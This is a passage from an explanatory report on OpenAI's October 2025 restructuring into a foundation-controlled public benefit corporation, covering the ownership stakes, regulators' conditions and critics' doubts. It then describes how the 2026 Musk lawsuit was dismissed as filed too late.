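OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, about four months after Wiggers left TechCrunch. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft, which could have blocked the deal, took about 27%, a stake worth $135 billion according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Employees and other investors held the rest. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

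The foundation's 26% stake wouldn't normally be enough to control the corporation, but the foundation can also appoint and remove its directors. OpenAI promised Jennings that the foundation would keep this right. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before the deal closed, also records that the nonprofit retains control.

Delaware also secured conditions on safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the foundation's board keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can review OpenAI's technology and stop a product's release. By October 2026, the foundation also had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the corporation's board.

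That last condition shows how much the two boards could overlap. If nearly all the foundation's directors also run the corporation, they would mostly be supervising themselves. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but a weak one, since it was reversed within five days.

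The result was still much closer to what the critics wanted than the December plan had been. Not for Private Gain compared the two and described the December plan as a typical public benefit corporation alongside a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta of California promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Attorney General Jennings said her office was "not shy" about going to court.

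OpenAI was probably right when it argued in December that investors would want conventional shares, but keeping the nonprofit in control did not deter them. The company's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $852 billion by May 2026. Either investors had minded the cap on their returns more than the nonprofit's control, or they agreed with Weissman that the nonprofit was unlikely to use that control.

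### Musk's trial and OpenAI's ownership

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, after the restructuring was complete. He now wanted the court to undo it, restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation and remove Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). He also sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. Over three weeks in Oakland, the jury heard from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Nadella and the former directors Toner and McCauley.

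On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

The verdict left open the question that she had called a toss-up. The jurors considered only the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), and did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also didn't reach the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away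 its staff for a rival. Musk announced that he would appeal. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal court will probably consider only a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

Two of the claims Wiggers relayed in November 2024 were therefore never properly tested. Musk won no damages, so whether OpenAI could have paid them didn't matter. The trial did show that at least one OpenAI leader had become extremely rich, though the stake disclosed was Brockman's, which he testified was worth about $30 billion. The figure doesn't show that he acquired the stake improperly. OpenAI argued that Musk's donations came without conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

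A 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion at the valuation OPB reported in May 2026, although the foundation's percentage will have fallen if OpenAI has sold new shares since October 2025. By May 2026, OpenAI was preparing to go public, possibly at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. The foundation kept its power to appoint and dismiss the directors who would run the listed company.
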